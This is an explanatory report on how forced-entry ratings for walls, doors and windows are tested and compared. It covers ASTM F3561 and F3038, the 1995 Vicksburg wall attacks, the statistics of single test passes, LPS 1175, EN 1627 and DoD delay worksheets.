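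The laboratory fires ten 5.56 mm rifle rounds at a complete window in a set pattern. The bullets may go through. Within two hours, the laboratory swings a round-nosed 45 kg steel weight into the damaged window, starting from a low height. If the window withstands two blows from that height, the laboratory raises the weight to the next level.

F3561 has eight levels. The energy of the blow is the weight's mass times gravitational acceleration times the height of the drop. The weight drops 152 mm at Level 1, delivering 68 joules, and 1.22 meters at Level 8, delivering 542 joules.

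The window fails if a rigid ball 152 mm across can pass through it after the shooting or after any blow. The tester can guide the ball by hand but can push with only 18 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-liter bottle of water. The smallest round hole that admits the ball has an area of about 180 square centimeters, less than a third of the smallest opening that admits the State Department's box. F3561 is therefore stricter about hole size, although its attack is much shorter and simpler.

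A standard test set has three identical specimens, and the lowest passing level among them becomes the rating. For a door, the laboratory tests the lock separately from the panel or glazing, and the door gets the lower of the two results.

F3561 measures whether a barrier stays closed after gunfire has damaged it. A ballistic test ends once the laboratory has checked for holes and fragments, so a window can pass without anyone pushing on it afterwards. But ASTM rules out using F3561 as a ballistic rating. A Level 8 door could still let all ten bullets through and injure the people behind it.

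A planner also can't use the result to estimate how many minutes a door would hold against people who keep attacking it. The pendulum hits only where the procedure directs it, whereas a human team can change tools or concentrate on damage as it appears. A high level is evidence that the door will survive a few hard blows after a shooting.

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Forced-Entry-Resistance of Fenestration Systems* (2025) keeps the two-stage attack and still allows bullets to pass through. It covers only openings that people can approach from the ground or another walking surface. Its statement of purpose refers to a hole that admits either the test shape or the nose of the swinging weight, whereas the 2022 edition mentioned only the test shape.

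## Thirteen test attacks on five-minute walls

A laboratory may attack each component of an element only once before giving it a forced-entry rating, so the rating's reliability depends on how much results vary between attempts. Malone and Watt's 1995 tests give some idea of this variation, because the same two men attacked several walls in quick succession, often at more than one place on the same wall.

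The tests took place at the US Army's Waterways Experiment Station in Vicksburg, Mississippi. The State Department wanted a wall that would resist two attackers for five minutes and that builders could put up cheaply at foreign posts with locally available materials. Its buildings office designed four panels, each 8 by 8 feet. Two were wood stud walls and two were hollow concrete block, and all four had layers of wood and plasterboard on both sides. After the attacks on the two masonry panels, the station's staff rebuilt them with one less layer of wood on the attacked side and had the team attack them again. Counting the rebuilt panels separately, the team made 13 attacks on six panels in two days.

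Both attackers were 19 years old and very fit, and they weighed 240 and 180 pounds. They had done some construction work but had never taken part in a forced-entry test.

| Panel | Wall | Times in order of attack (minutes:seconds) | Broken through within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wood studs, faced with boards | 4:56, 3:11, 3:35, 2:45 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | Wood studs, faced with plywood | Unbroken at 5:00, 2:50, 4:50, 5:12, 5:49 | 2 of 5 |
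| 3 | Masonry with plywood, original design | 14:31 | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | Masonry with boards, original design | Unbroken at 5:00 | 0 of 1 |
| 5 | Panel 4 with one less layer | 3:01 | 1 of 1 |
| 6 | Panel 3 with one less layer | 4:48 | 1 of 1 |

The times leave out the breaks between rounds. On panel 3, for example, the two men worked in three rounds and rested for 25 minutes after the first and 20 minutes after the second. Without these breaks, they would probably have needed longer than 14:31.

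The attackers got through within five minutes in eight of the 13 attacks. Malone and Watt judged the stud walls "largely unsatisfactory" at the five-minute level, but thought that a stud wall with more layers or larger studs might still work. They concluded that only the two original masonry walls had shown "with a high degree of certainty" that they could hold for five minutes, although the team had attacked each of those walls only once.

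### How much the times varied on one wall

The quickest attack on the first stud wall took 2:45 and the slowest took 4:56, 1.8 times as long, although the same two men made both attacks in a single morning. On the second stud wall, the completed attacks took between 2:50 and 5:49, a ratio of just over two.

Some of this variation came from the choice of where to attack. Seven of the nine attacks on stud walls were meant to compare four types of metal connector that hold the studs in position, so the deputy test director sent the attackers to different places on each wall. Even so, two attacks at the same type of connector gave results of 2:45 on the first wall and 5:12 on the second. Malone and Watt thought one of the four types seemed the strongest, but they called the data somewhat inconclusive.

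A rating depends on the lowest time, and by that measure the two stud walls were practically equal, at 2:45 and 2:50. The second wall did better on average. Its four completed attacks took an average of 4:40, compared with 3:37 for the first wall, and its remaining attack was still unsuccessful at five minutes.

In three of the team's five attacks on the second wall, the attackers were not through at five minutes. At another place on the same wall, they got through in 2:50. If the team had made only one of the five attacks, chosen at random, the wall would have had a 60 percent chance of passing.

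This also makes the comparison between the stud walls and the original masonry walls a little unfair, because the attackers had nine chances to find a quick way through a stud wall and only two on the original masonry. If they had stopped after their first attack on panel 1, that wall's lowest time would have been 4:56, four seconds short of a pass. More attacks on the masonry could only have lowered its lowest time or left it unchanged.

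Small differences mattered because four of the 13 times were within 12 seconds of the five-minute limit. In one of those attacks, on panel 6, a piece of the wall hit the stand that held the clock, and the clock fell. The test stopped at 4:38 for about 20 minutes. The attackers then needed only ten more seconds, but they might have taken a little longer without the unplanned rest.

### Practice and a change of team

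The first attack took 4:56. The second began less than an hour later and took 3:11, 35 percent less. Between the two, the attackers changed how they took turns, and they kept the new arrangement for the rest of the series. Malone and Watt described it as much more efficient.

Practice may not explain the whole improvement, because the connectors at the site of the second attack had only about a third of the load rating of those at the first. But a gain of 1:45 is large compared with a five-minute rating, so even part of it could determine whether a wall passes.

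Laboratories that run these tests regularly presumably have teams past this stage. Their ratings should therefore be lower than those a team of beginners would produce, which is safer for a planner. A spontaneous mob would mostly be beginners too, and some might lose time as the two men in Vicksburg did.

The team changed only once, when the station's technician replaced the heavier attacker for the first attack on panel 2. This was the only attack on a stud wall in which the team did not get through. After five minutes, the two men had made only a small opening.

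The wall may have held because the 240-pound man was absent, or because the attack was at the type of connector that Malone and Watt considered strongest, which was also the site of the slowest attack on panel 1. One attack is not enough to separate the effect of the substitute from that of the connector.

### Two lost tools

In the fourth attack on panel 2, the attackers lost one of their two main tools at 3:53 and the other at 4:40, both through the hole they had made. The State Department's standard did not allow them to fetch the tools. They tried to push the test shape through the hole, but it didn't fit, and time ran out.

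After a 15-minute break, the deputy director gave the tools back and restarted the clock. The attackers were through in 12 seconds.

The wall held at this place for the required five minutes, but Malone and Watt classed the result as inconclusive. The attackers, standing on a raised platform, had lost tools that they could have reached at ground level. With those tools, they would probably have got through in time. The pass therefore depended on the rule about lost tools and on the height of the attack.

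### One layer less

Panel 6 was panel 3 rebuilt with one layer of plywood on the attacked side instead of two. It held for 4:48, about a third as long as panel 3's 14:31.

Malone and Watt explained that the outer layers protected the masonry and that the layers on both sides held it in place after it broke. A layer of plywood might not last long by itself, but it can add much more time as part of a wall.

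The two tests differed in more than the missing layer. The attackers worked on the original wall from a raised platform and on the modified one from the floor. The modified wall was also a repaired panel that they had already attacked in another place, and the earlier damage may have weakened it. Both differences would tend to make the second attack quicker, so the missing layer may account for less than the full 9:43.

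The other pair of masonry walls gives some support for a large effect. The attackers worked at floor level on both. They had not broken through the original after five minutes, but they broke through the version with one fewer layer in 3:01.

A small cost saving during an embassy's construction could turn a five-minute wall into a three-minute wall. An inspector might not notice, because both have the same plasterboard surface.

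### What a single pass proves

Suppose that a wall of a certain design has a fixed probability p of failing in a five-minute attack. It then has a probability of (1 − p)^n of passing n independent attacks in a row. One common convention is to rule out any value of p that would have made such a run of passes less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the highest value that is still possible:

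p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attacks, all passed | 95 percent upper bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

A wall that would fail 95 percent of attacks would still pass one in 20, so one pass, without other information, rules out very little. That doesn't mean the wall is likely to be that bad. Someone who treated every failure rate as equally likely before the test would, after one pass, estimate a one-in-three chance that the wall would fail the next attack.

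A laboratory would need 59 passes without a failure to bring the bound down to 5 percent. No standard requires that many, because the manufacturer would have to supply 59 doors if each attack required a new one.

Attacks on different components don't help much either. If a door with three dissimilar components passes ASTM's F3038 test, the team has made three full attacks, but only one on each component, so the bound for each is still 95 percent.

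A test sometimes provides more information than a pass. The original masonry wall that held for 14:31 lasted almost three times as long as it had to. If repeated attacks on it varied by a factor of about two, as they did on the stud walls, and 14:31 was the longest of those times, the shortest would be about seven minutes, which is still a pass. This estimate is fairly rough because it uses the variation from a different kind of wall, but it supports Malone and Watt's confidence much better than the pass alone does.

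Less is known about the other original masonry wall. The deputy director stopped the attack at five minutes, and after inspecting the damage, the testers didn't think it worthwhile to continue. The opening on the attacked side was small, which suggests that the wall would have lasted longer, but the test doesn't show how much longer.

### Why real attacks are not independent trials

The formula assumes that each attack is independent of the others and that every specimen is identical. Neither was true in Vicksburg.

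The attackers learned from one attack to the next. They may also have become tired, since they made seven attacks in less than six hours on the first day. Earlier attacks had already damaged some of the panels. The same people chose where to attack and ran every test, so any habit or mistake of theirs could have affected all 13 results.

Shared influences like these can make a long run of passes much less informative than the formula implies. Suppose half of all possible test teams would always defeat a door within the time limit and the other half never would. A laboratory that used one of the weaker teams would see no failures in 59 attacks. The formula would then give an upper bound of 5 percent on the probability of failure, but the true probability against a new team would be 50 percent. The laboratory would have to change the team to discover this.

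Specimens of the same design also differ in practice. Skilled carpenters, masons and welders from the station built the Vicksburg panels from engineering drawings. A contractor at a remote post may have less experienced workers or different wood. Factory products vary too, as the State Department found when some certified types of laminated glass failed because of poor bonding. A laboratory could attack 59 doors from one good batch and learn little about the next.

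### Does the choice of target make up for this?

Defenders of the single test can reasonably reply that the director, who has the plans, aims the attack at the weakest places, while a mob may waste its effort on a strong part of the door. ASTM also requires the director to impress a "sense of urgency" on the team. A door that is fairly likely to fail the test could therefore be much less likely to fail against a mob.

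This is probably right on average, but the Vicksburg results suggest that a mob without plans could have done just as well on one of the walls. In two of the nine attacks on stud walls, the team attacked the part that Malone and Watt thought real attackers would be most likely to choose, rather than a connector. Those attacks took 3:35 and 2:50, and the second was the quickest of the five on that wall.

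A harsh test can also be inconsistent. Two directors can look at the same drawings and disagree about where the door is weakest. If one guesses wrong, the door may get a rating it would not have received from the other. Careful targeting should generally lower the measured times, but a buyer still can't tell whether a particular pass was lucky.

### Other evidence on repeated tests

*Barrier Penetration Tests* (1974), by Raymond Moore of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), reports attacks on 16 barrier panels, most of them built to test experimental ways of reinforcing weak existing structures. Working times averaged 7.85 minutes and ranged from 1.52 to 25.56 minutes. The range mostly reflects differences in design and tools from panel to panel, so it can't be used to estimate how much repeated attacks on the same design would vary.

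Engineers sometimes rely heavily on a single test result, as in a more recent project. In *Development of a Cost-Effective CLT Panel Capable of Resisting DOS/DOD Design Basis*, Weaver, Lo Ricco and colleagues (2020) studied whether the State Department could replace concrete and steel with cross-laminated timber, which is made by gluing layers of lumber together at right angles. A laboratory attacked one 8-by-8-foot panel under the department's 60-minute procedure. The team made a first hole after about 24 minutes but needed 44 minutes to get the test shape through.

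On the State Department's scale, 44 minutes is enough for a 15-minute rating but not a 60-minute one. Weaver and colleagues concluded that a panel of the same construction in virtually any softwood should meet the 15-minute requirement. They also thought the steel or harder wood needed to stop bullets would likely raise the time to over 60 minutes.

The first conclusion seems fairly safe. The panel lasted almost three times as long as required, and the project had deliberately used a soft, light wood as its baseline. Even an attack that took half as long would have needed about seven minutes. The second conclusion is more speculative, because nobody attacked a reinforced panel with hand tools. The attack also tested only one part of the panel, and Weaver and colleagues noted that the seams between panels and the areas around doors and windows still needed work.

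The same project tested bullet resistance more carefully. The laboratory fired each of three types of round three times at each of eight designs, 72 shots in all, and the project counted a design as resisting a round only if it stopped all three shots. The main reason for the difference is probably that repeating a shot is much cheaper than repeating a 44-minute attack on a large panel.

A forced-entry test is easier to repeat when a machine strikes the specimen, because human testers tire and learn from earlier attempts. ASTM's F3561 uses a swinging weight and calls for three identical specimens. For doors, the laboratory tests the panel or glass on two specimens and the lock on only one, unless the manufacturer asks it to test both on every door. If all three doors pass under the standard procedure, the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is 78 percent for the panel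 or glass and 95 percent for the lock.

The testing company Intertek applied the requirement for several specimens in a report on a window it had tested under the 2023 edition of F3561. The client had submitted only one specimen for one of the test series, so Intertek wrote that it would need to do more testing to determine the actual rating. Under F3038, in which people carry out the attacks, a laboratory can issue a rating, expressed in minutes, after testing a single specimen.

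Even for the machine test, ASTM gave no figures for precision (how closely repeated tests agree) or bias (a consistent error in one direction), on the grounds that the results are "nonquantitative." That description is a little odd for a test with eight numbered energy levels, although the outcome at each level is only pass or fail. ASTM also states in the standard that nobody can identify and reproduce a real forced-entry threat with scientific precision.

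ASTM's glass standard, *Standard Test Method for Security Glazing Materials And Systems*, states that its procedure is based on field experience rather than laboratory analysis. The fence standard, *Standard Practice for Testing Forced Entry, Ballistic and Low Impact Resistance*, states that years of laboratory work would normally support such a procedure, but that the need for resistant products was too urgent to wait. Both standards describe their results as a basis for comparing products, which requires less evidence than predicting how long a product will last in a real attack. But a comparison can still be wrong if the products perform similarly. On the Vicksburg stud walls, a difference of one minute could easily have come from the place of attack or the team's experience.

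To measure the variation between laboratories, several of them would have to attack identical specimens, each using its own team and director. Five laboratories making three attacks each would need 15 doors. They would also have to keep their results from one another until all the attacks were finished, so that no director could copy a successful choice of target.

The fence standard reduces the variation more cheaply. For up to five minutes, the team uses the same specified tools on every fence. The director then has up to 55 minutes to look for whatever works best on that fence. The first part makes fences easier to compare, and the director can use the second to find weaknesses that the first missed.

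## Other rating scales, and why minutes do not convert

Other bodies besides the State Department and ASTM rate doors and walls in minutes. The main British scale is LPS 1175, which belongs to the testing company BRE Global, and the main scale in the European Union is EN 1627. The Singapore Police Force, in *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* (2026), advises building owners not to compare standards directly, because there is "no correlation" between them. A product that holds for five minutes under one standard may not do so under another.

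### LPS 1175: a letter and a number

An LPS 1175 rating such as C5 has two parts. The letter, from A to H, stands for the tools and the number of attackers. The number is the delay in minutes, which can be 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20. This gives 48 possible ratings.

BRE Global's *Loss Prevention Standard LPS 1175* (2020) is publicly available and contains the full rules of Issue 8.1. The latest version is Issue 8.2, according to *General Security*, a page from the British police scheme Secured by Design. BRE Global raises the number after the decimal point only for minor changes, so the basic rules should be the same in both.

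| Toolkit | Attackers | Most tools each may bring | Kind of attack | Rating that replaced the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 kg | Opportunist with easily concealed tools | A1, formerly SR1 |
| B | 1 | 5 kg | More determined opportunist | B3, formerly SR2 |
| C | 1 | 10 kg | Deliberate entry to well-protected premises | C5, formerly SR3 |
| D | 1 | 20 kg | Experienced attacker | D10, formerly SR4 |
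| E | 1 | 25 kg | Experienced attacker with stronger power tools | E10, formerly SR5 |
| F | 2 | 25 kg | Professional attack on high-value storage | F10, formerly SR6 |
| G | 2 | 25 kg | As F, with more powerful tools | G10, formerly SR7 |
| H | 2 | 25 kg | Extreme means, short of vehicles, guns or explosives | H20, formerly SR8 |

A manufacturer sends BRE Global its drawings, its installation instructions and the rating it hopes to get. BRE Global chooses the size of the specimen. If the product comes in several sizes, BRE Global picks those likely to be weakest, so that the result covers the whole range. The manufacturer must then install the specimen in the weakest way its instructions allow. For a door, that means the largest permitted gaps and the fewest fixings.

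In an LPS 1175 test, a team leader directs the attack, as the test director does under ASTM's F3038. But the LPS 1175 team knows more about the specimen than ASTM's attackers, who are not allowed to inspect it. The team can make exploratory attacks first and then use the method it expects to take the least time.

Before each attack, the attackers choose tools from the right category, up to the weight limit. Two attackers pool their tools, so they can bring 50 kg. They can't bring every type of tool within that limit, but they may choose a different kit for the next attack.

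The laboratory uses two clocks, one for working time only and one for the whole test, including rests, tool changes and pauses for inspection. The whole test can last up to 10 minutes for a 1-minute rating, 15 minutes for a 3-minute rating, 20 for 5, 30 for 10, 45 for 15 and 60 for 20.

The attack ends when the test shape goes through, when either clock runs out, or when the leader decides the attack isn't making progress. A method that needs a lot of preparation can therefore fail because the second clock runs out. If a team spent 22 of its 30 minutes on rests and tool changes, it would have only eight left for the work. As with the rests in ASTM's test, a planner shouldn't add the time spent on rests and tool changes to the delay.

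The team must make enough attacks to show that every part of the product holds for the required time. It may attack only places that earlier attacks haven't weakened, and the manufacturer has to supply more samples if the team runs out of such places. Hilson writes in *Security Perimeters* that 95 percent of products fail at the first attempt.

A product can also have different ratings at different times of day, depending on how it is locked. BRE Global tests a door with every lock engaged, and again in the least secure state that still counts as locked. The door needs to reach only A1 in the second test, so a door rated D10 at night might resist pocket-sized tools for one minute while staff are using it.

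The rating does not cover bullets, explosives, vehicles or chemicals, and it assumes that the surrounding wall is at least as strong as the product. For fences, it also excludes climbing and tunneling. But BRE Global requires a fence with a 20-minute rating to be at least five meters high, presumably because an attacker who could easily climb the fence would not spend 20 minutes cutting through it. Manufacturers are not allowed to mark the rating where an attacker could see it.

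### Separating the threat from the delay

Until January 2019, LPS 1175 had eight ratings, SR1 to SR8. A buyer who wanted more minutes of resistance usually had to choose a rating tested against a stronger set of tools, and pay for a product that could resist them.

Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* gives the example of a remote building that needs protection from petty thieves. Help is far away, so the owner needs at least five minutes of delay, but only against simple tools. Under the old scale, SR2 gave three minutes, and the first rating to give five was SR3, which required resistance to toolkit C. Under Issue 8, the owner can ask for A5 or B5. An expensive shop in a city center may face professionals with power tools but need only about two minutes, because the police are close. The old scale offered at least 10 minutes against such tools, but the shop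 can now ask for three.

The disadvantage is that buyers can no longer rank all the ratings. SR4 was always better than SR3. A C5 door should also meet B5, because toolkit C contains everything in toolkit B and the attacker may carry more. But C5 and B10 can't be ranked, because a C5 door has resisted stronger tools while a B10 door has resisted for longer. Which is better depends on the expected attacker and how soon help will arrive.

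Even the old and new names for a rating are not exactly equivalent. SR6 became F10, but Issue 8 also added a second attacker for the three highest toolkits, introduced the weight limits, and replaced mains-powered tools with portable ones. Manufacturers did not have to resubmit their approved products, according to *An effective response to risk diversity*, a City Security Magazine article by the head of a fence company. An SR6 fence may therefore have held for 10 minutes against one person, while an F10 fence held against two. Toolkit E in Issue 7 also became toolkit F in Issue 8. A buyer needs to know the issue number as well as the rating.

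### EN 1627 and its resistance classes

EN 1627 sorts doors, windows, curtain walls, grilles and shutters into six classes, RC1 to RC6. Products are tested under three companion standards. The laboratory applies a steady load in EN 1628 and strikes the product in EN 1629, and a person attacks it with tools in EN 1630. The striking test applies only to classes 1 to 3, according to the contents list of the standard published by DIN, the German standards body. The 2021 editions are current, according to the catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body.

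The timed attack by a person begins at RC2, which requires three minutes. According to SITEC's *What is burglary resistance?*, RC3 requires five minutes of working time in a test of up to 20 minutes. Thermosash gives 10 minutes of working time in a 30-minute test for RC4, 15 in 40 for RC5 and 20 in 50 for RC6. Working time and total test time are limited almost exactly as they are in LPS 1175, and the total limits are identical for five and 10 minutes of working time.

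According to Buildwise (2023), the Belgian building research institute, each class adds a set of tools to those of the classes below, so a laboratory tests an RC3 window with the first three sets. RC4 adds heavier hand tools and a battery drill, and RC5 and RC6 add other power tools. One person carries out each attack.

EN 1627 differs from LPS 1175 mainly in the kind of attacker it assumes. According to Thorpe, in *Meesons defines LPS 1175 and EN1627-30:2011*, EN 1627 assumes a burglar who wants to stay quiet. Up to RC3, it therefore restricts which tools the tester may use and whether the tester may strike the product with them. LPS 1175 has no such restriction, and BRE Global covers intruders who avoid noise in a separate standard, LPS 2081.

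RC3 assumes a burglar who tries to stay quiet. That is reasonable for an apartment with neighbors on both sides, but not for an embassy, because a mob doesn't care about being heard. An RC3 rating is therefore a poor guide to how long a door would last in the kind of attack the State Department had in mind.

EN 1630 also has a narrower scope. It doesn't apply to walls and roofs, and it doesn't test how firmly the product stays attached to the building.

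The UK committee voted against the 2021 editions of all four standards and then appealed against them, according to the foreword to BSI's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), the British edition of EN 1630. The committee thought that the standards missed some methods known to British burglars, and that repeated tests would not give consistent enough results. BSI, the national standards body, had to publish them anyway because it belongs to the European standards organization.

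The European foreword to the same document makes nearly the opposite claim about repeatability. It describes EN 1630's rules for how testers use the tools as an advantage, because they make results easier to reproduce. Neither foreword gives figures. Detailed instructions probably make results more consistent between laboratories, but they also leave the tester less free to do what a resourceful attacker would.

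### The British government's standard

The UK government has had its own test, the Manual Forced Entry Standard (MFES). It belongs to the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical security for government sites and critical infrastructure. NPSA keeps a catalogue of products it considers suitable.

In September 2025, NPSA announced that it had stopped testing fences and gates against MFES and would remove them from the catalogue on January 1, 2026 (Goode, 2025, *Ending NPSA testing framework and its effect on security specifiers*). The fence maker Lochrin Bain wrote in *Navigating changes to the NPSA testing framework* that NPSA had cited a lack of funds and that the testing had ended some time before.

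Goode's article doesn't give the times, tools or team sizes in MFES, so its readers can't compare an MFES fence with an LPS 1175 one. The article relies heavily on a manufacturer that sells both kinds. Its advice to switch to LPS 1175 suits that company, but the alternative NPSA mentioned, the British fencing standard BS 1722, lets manufacturers certify their own products.

BRE Global's newer public standard, LPS 1673, draws on government research by NPSA and covers violent attempts to get in, according to BRE's *Assuring protection against forced entry*. NPSA's *Threat Information* page lists its guide to the forced-entry standards used in Britain.

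### Counting blows instead of minutes

Some tests of security glass replace the clock with a count. One American scale for prison glazing, which Insulgard's *Forced Entry Ratings* reproduces, has four grades:

| Grade | Nominal time | Blows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 600 |
| 2 | 40 minutes | 400 |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 200 |
| 4 | 10 minutes | 100 |

The minutes are the number of blows divided by 10, so a "60-minute" grade means 600 blows at one every six seconds. Two prisoners taking turns might manage one blow every two seconds, and the glass would then delay them for only 20 minutes, even if it performed exactly as it had in the laboratory.

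H.P. White used a similar approach in its TP-0500 procedure, which has five levels. According to Security Magazine, the level depends on the number of blows for hammers and chisels, and on minutes for torches and chemicals. ASTM's F1233, *Standard Test Method for Security Glazing Materials And Systems*, is similar. The laboratory carries out a fixed series of attacks, and the standard excludes power tools and anything that takes more than two people to carry and use.

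Counting blows makes two kinds of glass easier to compare, because the glass receives every blow even if the tester tires, though the later ones may be weaker. In a timed test, a tired tester who slows down in the last 10 minutes makes the test easier. But a tester following a fixed series of blows can't exploit damage as it appears, which is much of what a team does in a timed attack.

H.P. White also had a second set of procedures that used minutes throughout. UFGS, the older US military template, describes four levels of threat, each with times of 5, 15 and 60 minutes. Two people attacked at the lowest level, three at the next, and four at the two highest, where they also had power tools. H.P. White therefore rated threat and delay separately well before BRE Global did, and a five-minute rating from this one laboratory could refer to any of the four threat levels.

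### What "five minutes" means on four scales

| | State Department, Revision G (Amended) | ASTM F3038 | LPS 1175 | EN 1627 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the rating | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | A5 to H5 | RC3 |
| Attackers | Two | Six | One for A5 to E5, two for F5 to H5 | One |
| Tools | Hand tools, with a shorter list than at 15 or 60 minutes | Hand tools, with all of them available throughout | From small hand tools (A) to heavy cutting equipment (H), within a weight limit | Hand tools, with limits on noisy use |
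| Test shape | Box of 12 × 12 × 8 inches, or cylinder 12 inches across and 12 inches long | Elliptical cylinder, 400 × 225 mm and 300 mm high | Practically the same as ASTM's, with smaller shapes for products such as key safes | Templates for a larger person than LPS 1175 assumes |
| Clock | Ran without a break for five minutes in the 1995 wall tests | Stops for safety and photographs, and probably runs during tool changes | Working time only, in a test of up to 20 minutes | Working time only, in a test of up to 20 minutes |

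The ASTM test involves the most labor of the four, at 30 person-minutes, compared with 10 in the State Department's test and five in the RC3 test. LPS 1175 involves five or 10, depending on the toolkit. But labor is no better than minutes as a common unit, because the two people in an H5 test have equipment that would probably get them through many doors faster than six people with hand tools.

The standards also measure time differently. The State Department's test counted elapsed time, but a five-minute test under LPS 1175 or EN 1627 can take up to 20 minutes.

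### Why there is no conversion factor

A conversion factor between two tests would have to be the same for every product. Suppose door P holds for 20 minutes against hand tools and 4 against power tools, while door Q holds for 10 minutes against hand tools and 8 against power tools. Converting hand-tool times to power-tool times would mean multiplying by 0.2 for P and 0.8 for Q, so no single factor works for both.

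An average of the two factors would be misleading because it would still put P ahead of Q, although Q lasts twice as long against power tools. The factor depends on the door's materials and how its parts fit together, and a rating includes neither.

Because a rating is only a minimum, one door rated at five minutes might have given way at six minutes and another at 40, and multiplying both ratings by the same number can't recover the difference. Attack times on a single wall can also differ by a factor of two in the same test, as the two men in Vicksburg showed.

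Richard Flint, a manager at BRE, told Thorpe that BRE had used LPS 1175 to test many products rated under EN 1627, and that all of them did significantly worse. More than 90 percent of the RC4 products rated no higher than SR2. RC4 means 10 minutes of resistance, and SR2 means three minutes against toolkit B.

That figure calls for caution because BRE owns LPS 1175 and the article promotes a company whose doors have LPS 1175 ratings. Flint didn't give the number of products, and the comparison was with the 2011 edition of EN 1627. The products may not be typical either, since they came to BRE because buyers already doubted that the European rating suited their threat. Still, a drop from 10 minutes to three in nearly every case is too large for sales talk alone to explain. The remaining products did better than SR2, which is also evidence against a fixed conversion factor.

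If one test is at least as hard as another in every respect, including tools, attackers, test shape and timing, a product that passes the harder test should usually pass the easier one. This works fairly well within LPS 1175, and might also work between LPS 1175 and STS 202, a British standard from the company Warringtonfire with a similar range of tools and times. It doesn't work between ASTM's five-minute rating and LPS 1175's E5, because ASTM uses six attackers to LPS 1175's one, while LPS 1175 allows stronger tools.

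A US Army template in the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications (UFGS) once included a rough table matching commercial tests to the Army's own threat levels, mostly by comparing the tools. Class V of ASTM F1233, for instance, has tools similar to those in the Army's "low" level. The template didn't convert minutes, and it told designers to obtain a standard and become familiar with it before specifying anything.

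Buyers want alternatives because a project that accepts only one standard has fewer suppliers. The Singapore Police Force recommends that doors to critical rooms be certified to LPS 1175, EN 1627 "or equivalent", although the same guide warns against comparing the standards. This works if the owner first decides which attackers and tools the door must resist, and for how long, and then looks for a suitable class in each standard. Writing only "five minutes or equivalent" in the contract is not enough. The contract should also name the edition of each standard. The Singapore guide, published in June 2026, still describes the 2014 edition of ASTM F3038.

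### When tools improve faster than the standards

A rating also becomes less useful as the tools on sale get better. Hilson, who works for a company that sells access-control systems, says each toolkit in LPS 1175 reflects what criminals could get when BRE Global last revised it. Lithium-ion batteries have since made professional cutting tools available to anyone with £200. Police in Hampshire said that in January thieves used an angle grinder to get through a business's fence and stole six small excavators.

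BRE Global had anticipated part of this. Architectural Armour's *LPS 1270 & 1175 Tool Categories* reproduces an older list in which toolkit C had a 7.2-volt drill. Issue 8 raised that to 12 volts and replaced toolkit B's hand-cranked drill with a small battery drill. It also added 36-volt tools to toolkit F and 54-volt tools to toolkit G. In the highest toolkits, battery and petrol tools replaced mains-powered ones.

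Hilson thinks that these changes have kept LPS 1175 relevant, and criticises EN 1627 more sharply. It still has a 14.4-volt drill at RC4, and its power tools for RC5 and RC6 run on mains electricity, though few burglars will find a socket on the outside of a gate. The 2021 revision of EN 1630 added tests for locks and updated the pictures of the tool sets, but the list of significant changes in its foreword doesn't include stronger tools.

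The defense of LPS 1175 is only partly convincing. BRE Global published Issue 8 in January 2019. The 8.1 amendment corrected two small errors, and under the company's numbering rule 8.2 can't have changed much either, so the toolkits are nearly eight years old. Voltage is also an incomplete measure of a tool's power, which depends on current as well. A new 18-volt grinder can cut faster than one from 2019 and still be within the limit, so a door that passed in 2019 might fail the same test today.

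Products that BRE Global approved under Issue 7 are a bigger concern, since their makers didn't have to test them against the new tools. A buyer can ask when the laboratory tested the product and under which issue. Through its FARM project, NPSA is looking for materials that better resist modern tools.

This criticism applies more to the American tests, because they start from hand tools. Battery-powered cutting tools that one person can carry are now readily available, but ASTM didn't update its tool list when it reapproved F3038. The State Department may have accounted for them when it revised its standard in 2020, but only people with access to Revision H can check.

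## From rated parts to a rated building envelope

A forced-entry rating covers one element, but attackers can choose any element surrounding their target. The US Defense Department's *Design to Resist Forced Entry*, reissued in February 2026, includes a one-page worksheet for combining the separate ratings. Designers enter each element's delay, work out a rating for each defense layer (one complete ring of barriers and detection around an asset), and add the layer ratings to get a rating for the whole system.

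They fill in a separate worksheet for every asset, because DoD aims to protect particular things, such as secret documents, cash or weapons, rather than the building as a whole. Two rooms in one building can therefore have different system ratings. A designer may protect everything to the level the most threatened asset needs, but DoD expects that protecting each asset according to its own threat will usually be cheaper.

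### Five levels of threat

The worksheet has a box for the threat severity level, which is DoD's grade for the attackers' tools and weapons.

| Threat severity level | What the attackers may use |
|---|---|
| I | DoD requires no forced-entry resistance |
| II | A limited set of hand tools that attract little attention |
| III | Any hand tools and a limited set of power tools |
| IV | Any hand, power or thermal (flame-cutting) tools |
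| V | As Level IV, plus explosives |

Each level includes the tools of the levels below it. DoD assumes that attackers at the top of the scale also carry guns, but only to overpower guards.

The levels do roughly the same job as the letters in LPS 1175. An element can have a different delay at each level, so the designer needs to know the level before entering any minutes. The State Department's ratings don't use these levels, so a designer can't copy the minutes directly from one of its certificates.

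### What an element's delay includes

DoD publishes tables of delay times for walls, doors, windows, roofs, floors and utility openings. Each time is the sum of up to three parts:

delay = attack time + tool penalty + skill penalty

The attack time is how long testers in a laboratory took to make a 96-square-inch opening, the smallest that the State Department's box fits through. The tool penalty accounts for tools that are awkward to use, and the skill penalty accounts for people who use them inefficiently. Some tools have no penalty.

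DoD applies both penalties at Levels II and III. At Level IV it drops the skill penalty because it assumes the attackers know how to use their tools. At Level V it drops both because it assumes the attackers are skilled and also avoid tools that are too difficult for them.

If testers open a wall in six minutes with Level III tools, a one-minute tool penalty and a two-minute skill penalty bring the wall's delay to nine minutes. A well-trained team with the same tools would need only about seven. DoD's tables give only the total, so a designer can't subtract the skill penalty when the likely attackers are trained people with simple tools.

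The penalty is partly justified, because the two beginners in Vicksburg were much faster after their first attack. But the State Department and ASTM add nothing to the measured time, so a wall listed at nine minutes in DoD's tables may be weaker than one that lasts nine minutes in one of their tests.

Some of the figures are estimates from tests of similar materials. DoD tells designers to supplement its tables with other data, but only from actual testing or formal analysis. It warns that manufacturers' figures may come from limited tests, or from tests with different tools.

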